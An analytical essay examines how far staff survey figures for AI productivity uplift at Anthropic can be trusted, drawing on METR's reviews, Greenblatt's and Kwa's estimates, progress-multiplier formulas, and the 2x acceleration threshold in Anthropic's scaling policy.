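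For Opus 4.6, Anthropic polled 16 staff, whose estimates ranged from 30% to 700%. The mean fell from 220% in the earlier poll to 152%, while the median stayed at 100%. The lower mean is much more likely to reflect a change in who answered than a drop in usefulness, since Opus 4.6 was the more capable model. Anthropic had deliberately included infrastructure staff and people from general research channels, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It described the new estimates as more modest than those from earlier surveys of "superusers".

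One respondent can also move a mean this far. Without the person who answered 700%, the mean for Opus 4.6 would have been 115%. With only 16 answers, the median is imprecise too. Even if Anthropic had drawn the 16 people at random, a 95% confidence interval for the median would run from about the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest.

The poll included one better comparison between models. Anthropic asked participants how the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 compared with the previous one, from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, and nobody rated the latest improvement as larger. Each person compared models they had used, so differences between one group of respondents and the next could not distort the answer.

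In a podcast interview released on 13 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that coding models provided a "total factor" speed-up of 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. Staff had reported much higher average gains of 50% in August 2025 and 152% in February 2026. These figures need not conflict, because Amodei seems to have been describing the whole company's progress, while the staff were describing their own work.

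### METR's review of the February evidence

Opus 4.6 had passed most of Anthropic's automated tests of research ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a poll of 16 staff to conclude that the model could not do an entry-level researcher's job. The key question was whether it could do that job within three months, given better tools. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely", and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

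METR reviewed this evidence as part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and rated each of its objections by severity. It considered two problems with the survey significant:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have produced the same result as 16 who saw no chance at all.
- METR's own trial had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work. It was especially doubtful that they could judge how much better tools would improve a model they had barely used.

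METR rated the sample size and the framing as minor issues. The survey's title referred to "ASL 4", a level in Anthropic's safety policy, and the introduction said that staff's answers would be a main input in deciding whether the model had reached it. METR thought this could make people somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the level out, and so to understate what the model could do. Loyalty to the product would instead lead them to overstate it. A reader therefore needs to know what a survey was for before guessing the direction of its bias.

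METR's objection to the follow-up conversations was also minor. Anthropic had a good reason to hold them, since some of the five had given answers that seemed to contradict each other, such as a very low estimate of their own uplift. But it contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the conversations could only lower the count. Anyone who had wrongly answered "unlikely" had no chance to reconsider. Contacting everyone, or a random selection, would have avoided this.

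One of the five never gave a second direct answer to the question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied on outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a scientific field. It recommended that future surveys use a larger sample, offer an option such as "<1% chance" or let respondents choose any percentage, and report how long respondents had used the model.

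Most of METR's criticisms concern the question about replacing a researcher rather than the estimates of 30% to 700%, but its doubt about people's judgement applies to both.

### What Anthropic changed

METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer in the risk report. Anthropic had also changed its approach by April 2026, when it published the system card for Mythos Preview and METR was still working on its review. It no longer treated a poll as its main evidence, and relied instead on its staff's everyday experience with the model. It did poll 18 people, still a very small sample, about the model's strengths and limitations, and this time reported their answers without following them up. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these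 numbers would fall if it discussed the question with respondents.

The change makes the two polls easy to misread. Before the follow-up conversations, five of 16 people had said that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher or probably would within three months. The comparable figure for Mythos Preview is five of 18, so the uncorrected answers show no increase. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, contrasts the five Mythos Preview respondents with the Opus 4.6 count after the follow-up conversations, when nobody still thought the model could replace a researcher.

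Anthropic's next system card, for Opus 4.7, included an extended survey about Mythos, according to thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*. Most respondents reportedly did not expect Mythos to replace an entry-level researcher. They gave it nearly even odds of handling ambiguous week-long tasks, and thought it would probably manage clearly scoped tasks of the same length. Narrower questions like these are more informative than a single question about replacing a person, because they show which part of the job the model can't yet do.

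### What 4x could mean

Another survey result in the Mythos Preview system card has had far more attention. Anthropic asked technical staff about their "productivity uplift" compared with no AI assistance, and reported that the answers varied widely, with a geometric mean "on the order of 4×". The card does not give the question or the number of respondents, but the survey appears to be the March 2026 poll of 130 research staff that Anthropic described later.

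The figure would mean something different under each definition of uplift.

| Definition | What 4x would mean |
|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | A 40-hour week's work from before AI now takes ten hours |
| Uplift on new tasks | This week's work would have taken four weeks without AI |
| Value uplift | A week's work is worth four times what the same person would produce without AI |
| Serial labour acceleration | AI is as useful to Anthropic as having everyone work four times as fast at everything |
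| Parallel labour acceleration | AI is as useful to Anthropic as having four times the staff |
| Overall progress multiplier | AI makes Anthropic's models improve four times as fast |

Some of these readings are much harder to believe than others. Uplift on old tasks can't reach 4x for anyone who spent more than a quarter of their old working week on things AI does not speed up, such as meetings. Anthropic itself rejects the last reading. Uplift on new tasks can easily reach 4x, as with the academic's website.

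Anthropic later said the question covered only the kinds of projects staff would have worked on regardless. 4x is a very large claim if respondents followed that instruction, but a much more ordinary one if they were thinking about their present week. The figure is closer to the 3x median for speed in METR's 2026 survey than to the medians for value, which fits the second explanation. But Anthropic's staff also had a stronger model, so the comparison is not conclusive.

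### Greenblatt's case against 4x serial acceleration

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that a serial labour acceleration of 4x was very unlikely. He thought reasonably informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would put the figure closer to 1.5x, near his own guess of 1.55x.

Greenblatt also argued that Anthropic itself did not seem to treat the figure as serial acceleration. The system card estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what staff reported. In Greenblatt's model, the same doubling would take a serial acceleration of about 5x, and he understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x. Anthropic might have an unpublished model of AI progress that is very different from the public ones, in which case Greenblatt wanted it to publish the model or have outsiders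 review it. Or the survey might have mostly captured a general impression of how helpful AI felt, in which case 40x on the survey need not mean 40x in any precise sense.

This argument gives a good reason not to read 4x as serial acceleration, but it is weaker support for 1.55x. Greenblatt based that number on conversations with employees and his own use of AI models, not on measurements. Kwa's disputed estimate from merged code is above 2x, so a reader who rejects 4x doesn't have to accept 1.55x.

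### How far Anthropic trusts the figure

Anthropic said in the Mythos Preview card that it took the 4x figure seriously and found it consistent with its own experience of the model. But it put the overall progress multiplier below 2x, partly because promising ideas still need computing power for large-scale tests. It later said it expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than 4x.

In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions of its own. Anthropic looked into each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than staff had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases a person had specified the approach and the model had carried it out reliably. Anthropic admits that it followed up only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that staff underrated. Still, if staff overrated individual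 results at first, their early estimates of overall uplift may also have been too high.

### Comparing 4x with earlier figures

The median estimate for Opus 4.6 was 2x and the mean was about 2.5x. A few months later, the geometric mean for Mythos Preview was 4x. Todd treats these polls as a trend and puts the growth rate at around 16x a year, but doubts the absolute size of the figures, partly because of METR's early-2025 trial.

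The growth rate is doubtful too, because it compares different kinds of average. A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean of the same answers, so the geometric mean for Opus 4.6 was at most 2.52x. Measured by geometric means, reported uplift therefore grew at least 1.6-fold. But the respondents had also changed, from 16 people in mixed technical roles to 130 research staff. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the mean multiplier fell by about a fifth after the respondents changed, even though the model had improved. A change in respondents that raised the average could similarly account for part of the rise to 4x.

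### Informal reports of 12x

In the June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the new model was still well below the company's human engineers at automated AI research and that its abilities were improving at the expected rate. By November, Cotra was citing informal reports from Anthropic staff that internal models gave them an uplift of about 12x.

Cotra notes that 12x is surprisingly close to a separate estimate, about 10x, of how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. That estimate describes serial acceleration, so the agreement is meaningful only if staff also meant serial acceleration by 12x, and informal reports don't show whether they did. In April, the survey figure of 4x was about 2.6 times Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x for serial acceleration. If that ratio still held, 12x would correspond to a serial acceleration between 4x and 5x. The ratio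 may well have grown since, because faster tools make more low-value work worth doing.

An outside investigation has not made the staff reports much easier to judge. Lorica reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic in autumn 2026 and had access to its employee surveys. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

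The investigation changed METR's view of Anthropic's safety case. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### A checklist for readers

The questions below apply to any uplift figure from a staff survey. For the 4x poll, the answers suggest treating the figure as a rough upper limit on how much more valuable AI made a typical researcher's work. They don't justify using it in a forecast as a measure of serial labour acceleration.

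| Question | Answer for the 4x poll |
|---|---|
| What did staff have to estimate? | The system card mentions only "productivity uplift". Anthropic later described a question about projects staff would have worked on regardless. |
| What is the comparison? | No AI assistance. The card leaves open whether colleagues would lose AI too, and whether staff would have time to adjust. |
| Who answered? | 130 research staff, by the later account. The card gives no response rate and no breakdown by how heavily people used AI. |
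| Which average is it? | A geometric mean in the card and a median in the later account. The ordinary mean would be higher. |
| How much did people disagree? | Widely, according to Anthropic, but the card gives no range. |
| How carefully did people answer? | The card gives no indication. Anthropic later said that many may not have thought through the definition. |
| What could push answers up or down? | Staff may want to praise their company's product. They may also know that a high figure counts as evidence of risk. |
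| Does other evidence agree? | Partly. Kwa's estimate from merged code is above 2x, and Greenblatt's guess is 1.55x for serial acceleration. |
| Does the company reason as if the figure meant what it appears to mean? | Not if it means serial acceleration, since Anthropic thought that doubling the pace of progress would take about 40x. |
| Can it be compared with the previous figure? | Only loosely, because the sample and the type of average both changed. |

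## Turning an uplift estimate into a forecast

AI progress speeds up less than researchers do, because they still share the same chips for experiments and part of the progress comes from larger training runs. An analyst has to allow for both limits when converting researchers' uplift into an overall progress multiplier.

### From faster researchers to better models

Greenblatt's rough model has a formula for each limit:

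Algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Overall progress = 2/3 × algorithmic progress + 1/3

Labour is the serial labour acceleration, experiment compute is the multiple of chips available for experiments, and a result of 1 is the pace without AI. The exponents sum to one, so doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies it by only 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46. The second line assumes that two-thirds of progress comes from algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, which continue at the pace without AI.

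The table applies the formula to the median answers from METR's 2026 survey (1.4x to 2x for value, 3x for speed) and to the 4x from Anthropic's March poll, holding experiment compute fixed. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, so the table also includes both.

| Uplift | Overall progress, labour exponent 0.3 | Overall progress, labour exponent 0.55 | Overall progress, labour exponent 0.7 |
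|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.07x | 1.14x | 1.18x |
| 2x | 1.15x | 1.31x | 1.42x |
| 3x | 1.26x | 1.55x | 1.77x |
| 4x | 1.34x | 1.76x | 2.09x |

METR's respondents were a mixture of academics, engineers, researchers and founders, so their rows illustrate the formula and do not estimate the pace at any one company. The rows also show how much the survey question matters. With an exponent of 0.55, replacing the lowest value answer with the speed answer raises the gain in pace from 14% to 55%, a factor of four. Raising the exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the gain at 3x from 26% to 77%, a factor of three. An analyst who is unsure which answer and which exponent to use has a range from 7% to 77%.

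The two-thirds share is also uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast each source of progress has grown. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, while training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Measured in doublings, algorithms would then account for about 42% of progress, and an uplift of 3x would give 1.35x overall instead of 1.55x. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as a more recent estimate has it, their share would be about 60%, close to Greenblatt's.

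To find the exponents, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling the researchers increases headcount, while the formula uses speed. If doubling headcount is worth only a 2^0.7 = 1.62x increase in speed, a manager who agrees with Greenblatt's exponents should answer 1.62^0.55 = 1.3x. An analyst who took that answer to be about speed would conclude that the labour exponent was 0.39 rather than 0.55. It would be better to ask managers about staff who work twice as fast.

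Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30 times. If experiments limit research more strictly than the formula assumes, extra labour stops helping far sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive attempt to estimate how easily labour can replace experiment compute.

### The uplift that belongs in the formula

The formula's input is serial labour acceleration, and an estimate of speed uplift is a poor substitute for it. If everyone at a company were like the academic with the website, whose speed uplift was 3.9x and value uplift perhaps 1.1x, an analyst who used the speed figure would conclude that the company's models were improving 1.74 times as fast, whereas the value figure would give 1.04 times.

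An answer about headcount is also too high for the formula. If a company's AI is as useful as having four times the staff, and the coordination penalty is an exponent of 0.7, the serial figure is 4^0.7, or 2.64x. Overall progress is then 1.47x instead of the 1.76x in the table.

Value answers can cause the opposite error. Suppose a researcher spends much of the month waiting for experiments, takes this into account, and says that AI doubled the value of the month's work. That answer already accounts for limited compute, so algorithmic progress is 2x and overall progress is 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 = 1.67x. An analyst who enters 2x as labour gets 1.31x, because the formula adjusts for limited compute a second time. This double counting matters little for a web developer but a great deal for someone who trains large models. Comparing a company that has AI with one that has faster staff and the same number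 of chips avoids the problem, because compute limits both companies equally.

### Estimating uplift from merged code

Kwa's estimate from the eightfold rise in merged code avoids asking people how much faster they are. The basic model is:

Research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. If the amount of other work stays the same, uplift is 8^β. Kwa's 2.83x comes from setting β at 0.5. This is an estimate of serial labour acceleration, so it can go straight into Greenblatt's formula, where it gives overall progress of 1.51x.

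The choice of β matters most. The uplift would be 1.87x with a β of 0.3 and 4.29x with a β of 0.7. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked, so even this estimate depends partly on a survey question.

How easily code can replace other work barely affects the estimate, but only by coincidence. It has no effect when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4, and the eightfold rise considered here is close to that. For a much larger or smaller rise, an analyst would need to know how easily code can replace other work.

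Kwa also considers a version in which AI speeds up important code much less than unimportant code, which gives an uplift between 2.33x and 2.66x. If AI makes everything besides coding 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate rises to 3.22x.

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. Kwa doubts that this explains most of the rise, because most of it came after AI was already writing most of the code. Code per contributor was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI was already doing so, 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times in the second quarter. Kwa's impression is that later models are not much wordier. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, since researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it become longer than necessary.

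Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5x, which Greenblatt's formula converts to 1.44x overall progress. Several modest problems together could lower these estimates considerably. Suppose the new code is 1.5 times as wordy as the old and half of it is worthless. Useful code would then have risen by a factor of 8 / 3 = 2.7, giving an uplift of 1.63x and overall progress of 1.21x. Anthropic could narrow this range by having people or AI models strip samples of old and new code down to what is necessary, then comparing how much is left.

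### From a faster pace to a date

The simplest forecast divides the remaining time by the uplift. If a milestone is four years away at the old pace, METR's survey medians of 1.4x, 2x and 3x would put it about 2.9, 2.0 and 1.3 years away. This assumes that uplift stays constant, which is unlikely while the tools keep improving.

Forecasters also use current uplift as a sign of how capable AI already is, and this can matter more than the faster pace. If serial acceleration were 4x, the faster pace alone would bring Greenblatt's median for automated coding from four years away to 2.3, but he would have moved it to about 1.3. He says almost all of the change would come from learning that AI was further along than he had thought. A forecaster who mistakes a speed figure for serial acceleration therefore overestimates both how fast AI is improving and how close it is to the milestone.

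Greenblatt describes his formula as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, with somewhat different constants. The larger model also includes research taste, meaning skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Until recently, the project's forecasters had to set the taste figures by judgement.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill using eight research problems, such as choosing data for training a language model. Twenty AI models and 24 human experts designed experiments, and the same coding agent carried them all out. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time each model needed to match the best human attempt on each problem. The best model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months.

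Jaffe and Sherburn put this trend into the AI Futures model in place of figures from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its creators. The median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability that it arrives before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They call this a naive extrapolation. The problems in their study have clear scores and fast feedback, and hiding the scoring rule roughly halved the efficiency of the two AI models they tested that way.

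Even with a measured input, a forecaster still has to choose which quantity to use. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared the quality of the final results instead of the compute needed to reach a given result, they found no acceleration, because quality relative to the experts had doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The same experiments therefore support a much faster or a much slower forecast, depending on which measure better represents a researcher's contribution.

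### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

AI could also keep speeding up its own development without any more people or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. More capable AI adds to research effort, which improves algorithms, which makes AI more capable again. But each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so the acceleration sustains itself only if AI adds research effort quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

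They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale based on benchmark results. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. In their data, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year, so each doubling of efficiency came with a doubling of effort. To keep the pace from falling, AI would have to double research effort for every 4.5 points it gained, or raise it by about 15% a point. A larger increase per point would make progress accelerate.

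To estimate the actual return, Cunningham and colleagues use the 4x uplift from Anthropic's poll. AI's effect on engineering was not clearly above zero at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Anthropic's models gained 16 points between then and Opus 4.8. An uplift of 4x over 16 points is about 9% a point, well below the threshold. METR's survey medians would give 2%, 4% and 7%, so the conclusion is the same for every survey figure. Cunningham and colleagues also think 4x is very likely too high.

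The conclusion is less secure if the threshold is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list, but do not use, an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7.3% a point. Anthropic's 4x is above that threshold, METR's speed median of 3x is just below it at 6.9%, and the value medians are far below it. Whether AI progress seems able to sustain its own acceleration would then depend on the survey question.

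Another problem is that the threshold applies to research effort, which includes compute, while staff were describing their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that AI raises research output less than it raises people's productivity. First applying Greenblatt's exponent to the 4x figure lowers the return to about 5% a point, which is below both thresholds. The number of points is also approximate, because the poll was about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

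The 12x gain in later reports would work out to 15.5% per point over the same 16 points, just above the original threshold. But those reports are about internal models, which presumably score higher than Opus 4.8. The gain would then be spread over more points, which would lower the return again.

Jaffe and Sherburn point out that better experiments also make each chip more productive, which the 9% leaves out. With this gain included, the acceleration would sustain itself for most plausible values if AI ran all the research. If a third of the research budget still went to people, the acceleration would sustain itself only for the higher values, and not at all once experiments used more than about 30% of the budget.

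### How fast Anthropic's models have improved

Researchers can measure the pace of progress directly instead of predicting it from uplift. METR did this for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. The results below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x.

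Summaries can easily leave out the restriction to well-specified tasks. AP (2026), for example, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The restriction matters because benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear goals, and models could be improving more slowly at messier work.

Bot Mutiny also reports that the acceleration was only 1.4x when METR included models from every developer. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would suggest that the real change was smaller than 1.9x, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

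METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the overall progress multiplier is about 1.7x. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so readers can't check it. METR also thought that other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Some of the acceleration is visible only in models Anthropic has not released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system cards had recently put the acceleration at 1.5x or more, then at about 1.7x, and that adding the internal models raised the estimate to 1.9x. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed.

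The result surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. That fits Greenblatt's April guess that serial labour acceleration was 1.55x, which gives 1.18x in his formula. If METR is right, either uplift rose a lot after April or his guess was too low.

Other companies may not have accelerated as much as Anthropic. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, but by late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements may refer to different models or measures. Either way, an uplift reported at Anthropic is weak evidence about the pace elsewhere.

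### Working backwards from progress to uplift

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, used it to estimate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. The calculation runs in the opposite direction from Greenblatt's:

1. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast.
2. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has an exponent of 0.5. Researchers must then be 2² to 3² times as fast, or 4x to 9x.
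3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's hiring and its supply of compute have not sped up to match, so uplift has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra allows for several months of this and arrives at about 10x.

This 10x figure is close to the 12x in informal staff reports. Cotra calls the 10x very uncertain and considers substantially higher or lower figures plausible.

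The agreement is less impressive when the assumptions change. The next table applies Greenblatt's formula in reverse to show the uplift that would explain each possible speed-up if AI caused all of it. It leaves out Cotra's third step, which would raise every figure.

| Speed-up in overall progress | Uplift needed, labour exponent 0.3 | Uplift needed, labour exponent 0.55 | Uplift needed, labour exponent 0.7 |
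|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (lower end of METR's interval) | 6.5x | 2.8x | 2.2x |
| 1.9x (METR's central estimate) | 17x | 4.7x | 3.4x |
| 2.8x (upper end of METR's interval) | 78x | 11x | 6.5x |

A report of 12x fits this range, but so would 4x or 40x. Small differences in the pace of progress become large differences in uplift because the calculation raises the pace to a power, which is more than three when the exponent is 0.3.

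The dates don't quite match either. METR measured progress over a year, while the 12x is what staff reported at the end of it. Staff had reported a median of 2x in November 2025 and about 4x in March 2026. At an exponent of 0.55, reports of 2x, 4x and 12x imply overall progress of 1.31x, 1.76x and 2.95x, an average of about 2x. That is almost exactly what METR found, which looks like strong support for the self-reports.

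But the same reports would also pass the test under different assumptions. The average is 1.4x at an exponent of 0.3 and 2.5x at 0.7, both within the range of METR's analyses. If the true uplift had been half of what staff reported each time, the average at an exponent of 0.55 would be 1.5x, which is also within the range. The comparison therefore cannot show that the self-reports are accurate, because they would pass it even if they were twice the true uplift.

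METR's assessment is evidence against very low estimates. With an uplift of 1.2x, overall progress would be at most about 1.1x at any of the three exponents, so METR's central estimate could be right only if something other than AI had caused nearly all of the acceleration. If METR is right about AI's share of the acceleration, the evidence favours a several-fold uplift at Anthropic in late 2026.

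For a stricter test, forecasters could fix the exponents, the definition of uplift and the correction for harder discoveries before seeing the next staff survey, then predict the pace of progress over the following six months. An analyst who chooses these assumptions after seeing both the survey result and the measured pace can nearly always find reasonable values that make the two agree.

### Anthropic's threshold of 2x

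The conversion matters in practice because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing the risks of its models, refers to the pace of progress. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling of the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating the work rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

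A threshold based on pace can detect a problem that a test of full automation would miss. In its review of the February 2026 risk report, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before automating all of it.

The uplift needed to reach the threshold depends on which kind of progress has to double. Kwa found that doubling research progress alone would take an uplift of about 3.5x. For overall progress, which includes larger training runs, Greenblatt's formula gives 5.3x. The requirement is 3.7x with a labour exponent of 0.7 and 21x with an exponent of 0.3. A company that reports an uplift of 4x could therefore have crossed the threshold or be far below it.

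The baseline also matters. METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained pace. If Anthropic had sustained a pace 20% above that average for part of the period, METR's 1.9x would become 1.6x.

The second condition doesn't settle how much of the doubling AI has to cause. If AI only has to be the main reason for it, METR's 80% is enough. If AI has to double the pace by itself, METR's central figures give only about 1.7x. Because the threshold excludes growth in compute, progress can also become very fast before the threshold is met. In an example from Kwa, a company gets eight times as much compute over two years while its researchers' uplift reaches 3.5x. When the part due to AI first reached 2x, research would be going about five times as fast, ignoring the growing difficulty of new discoveries.

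Anthropic's position changed quickly in 2026. In April, it said the acceleration was well short of a sustained doubling due to AI. In early November, it told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed it.

The August risk report came between those dates, and its public and private versions differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly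 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".
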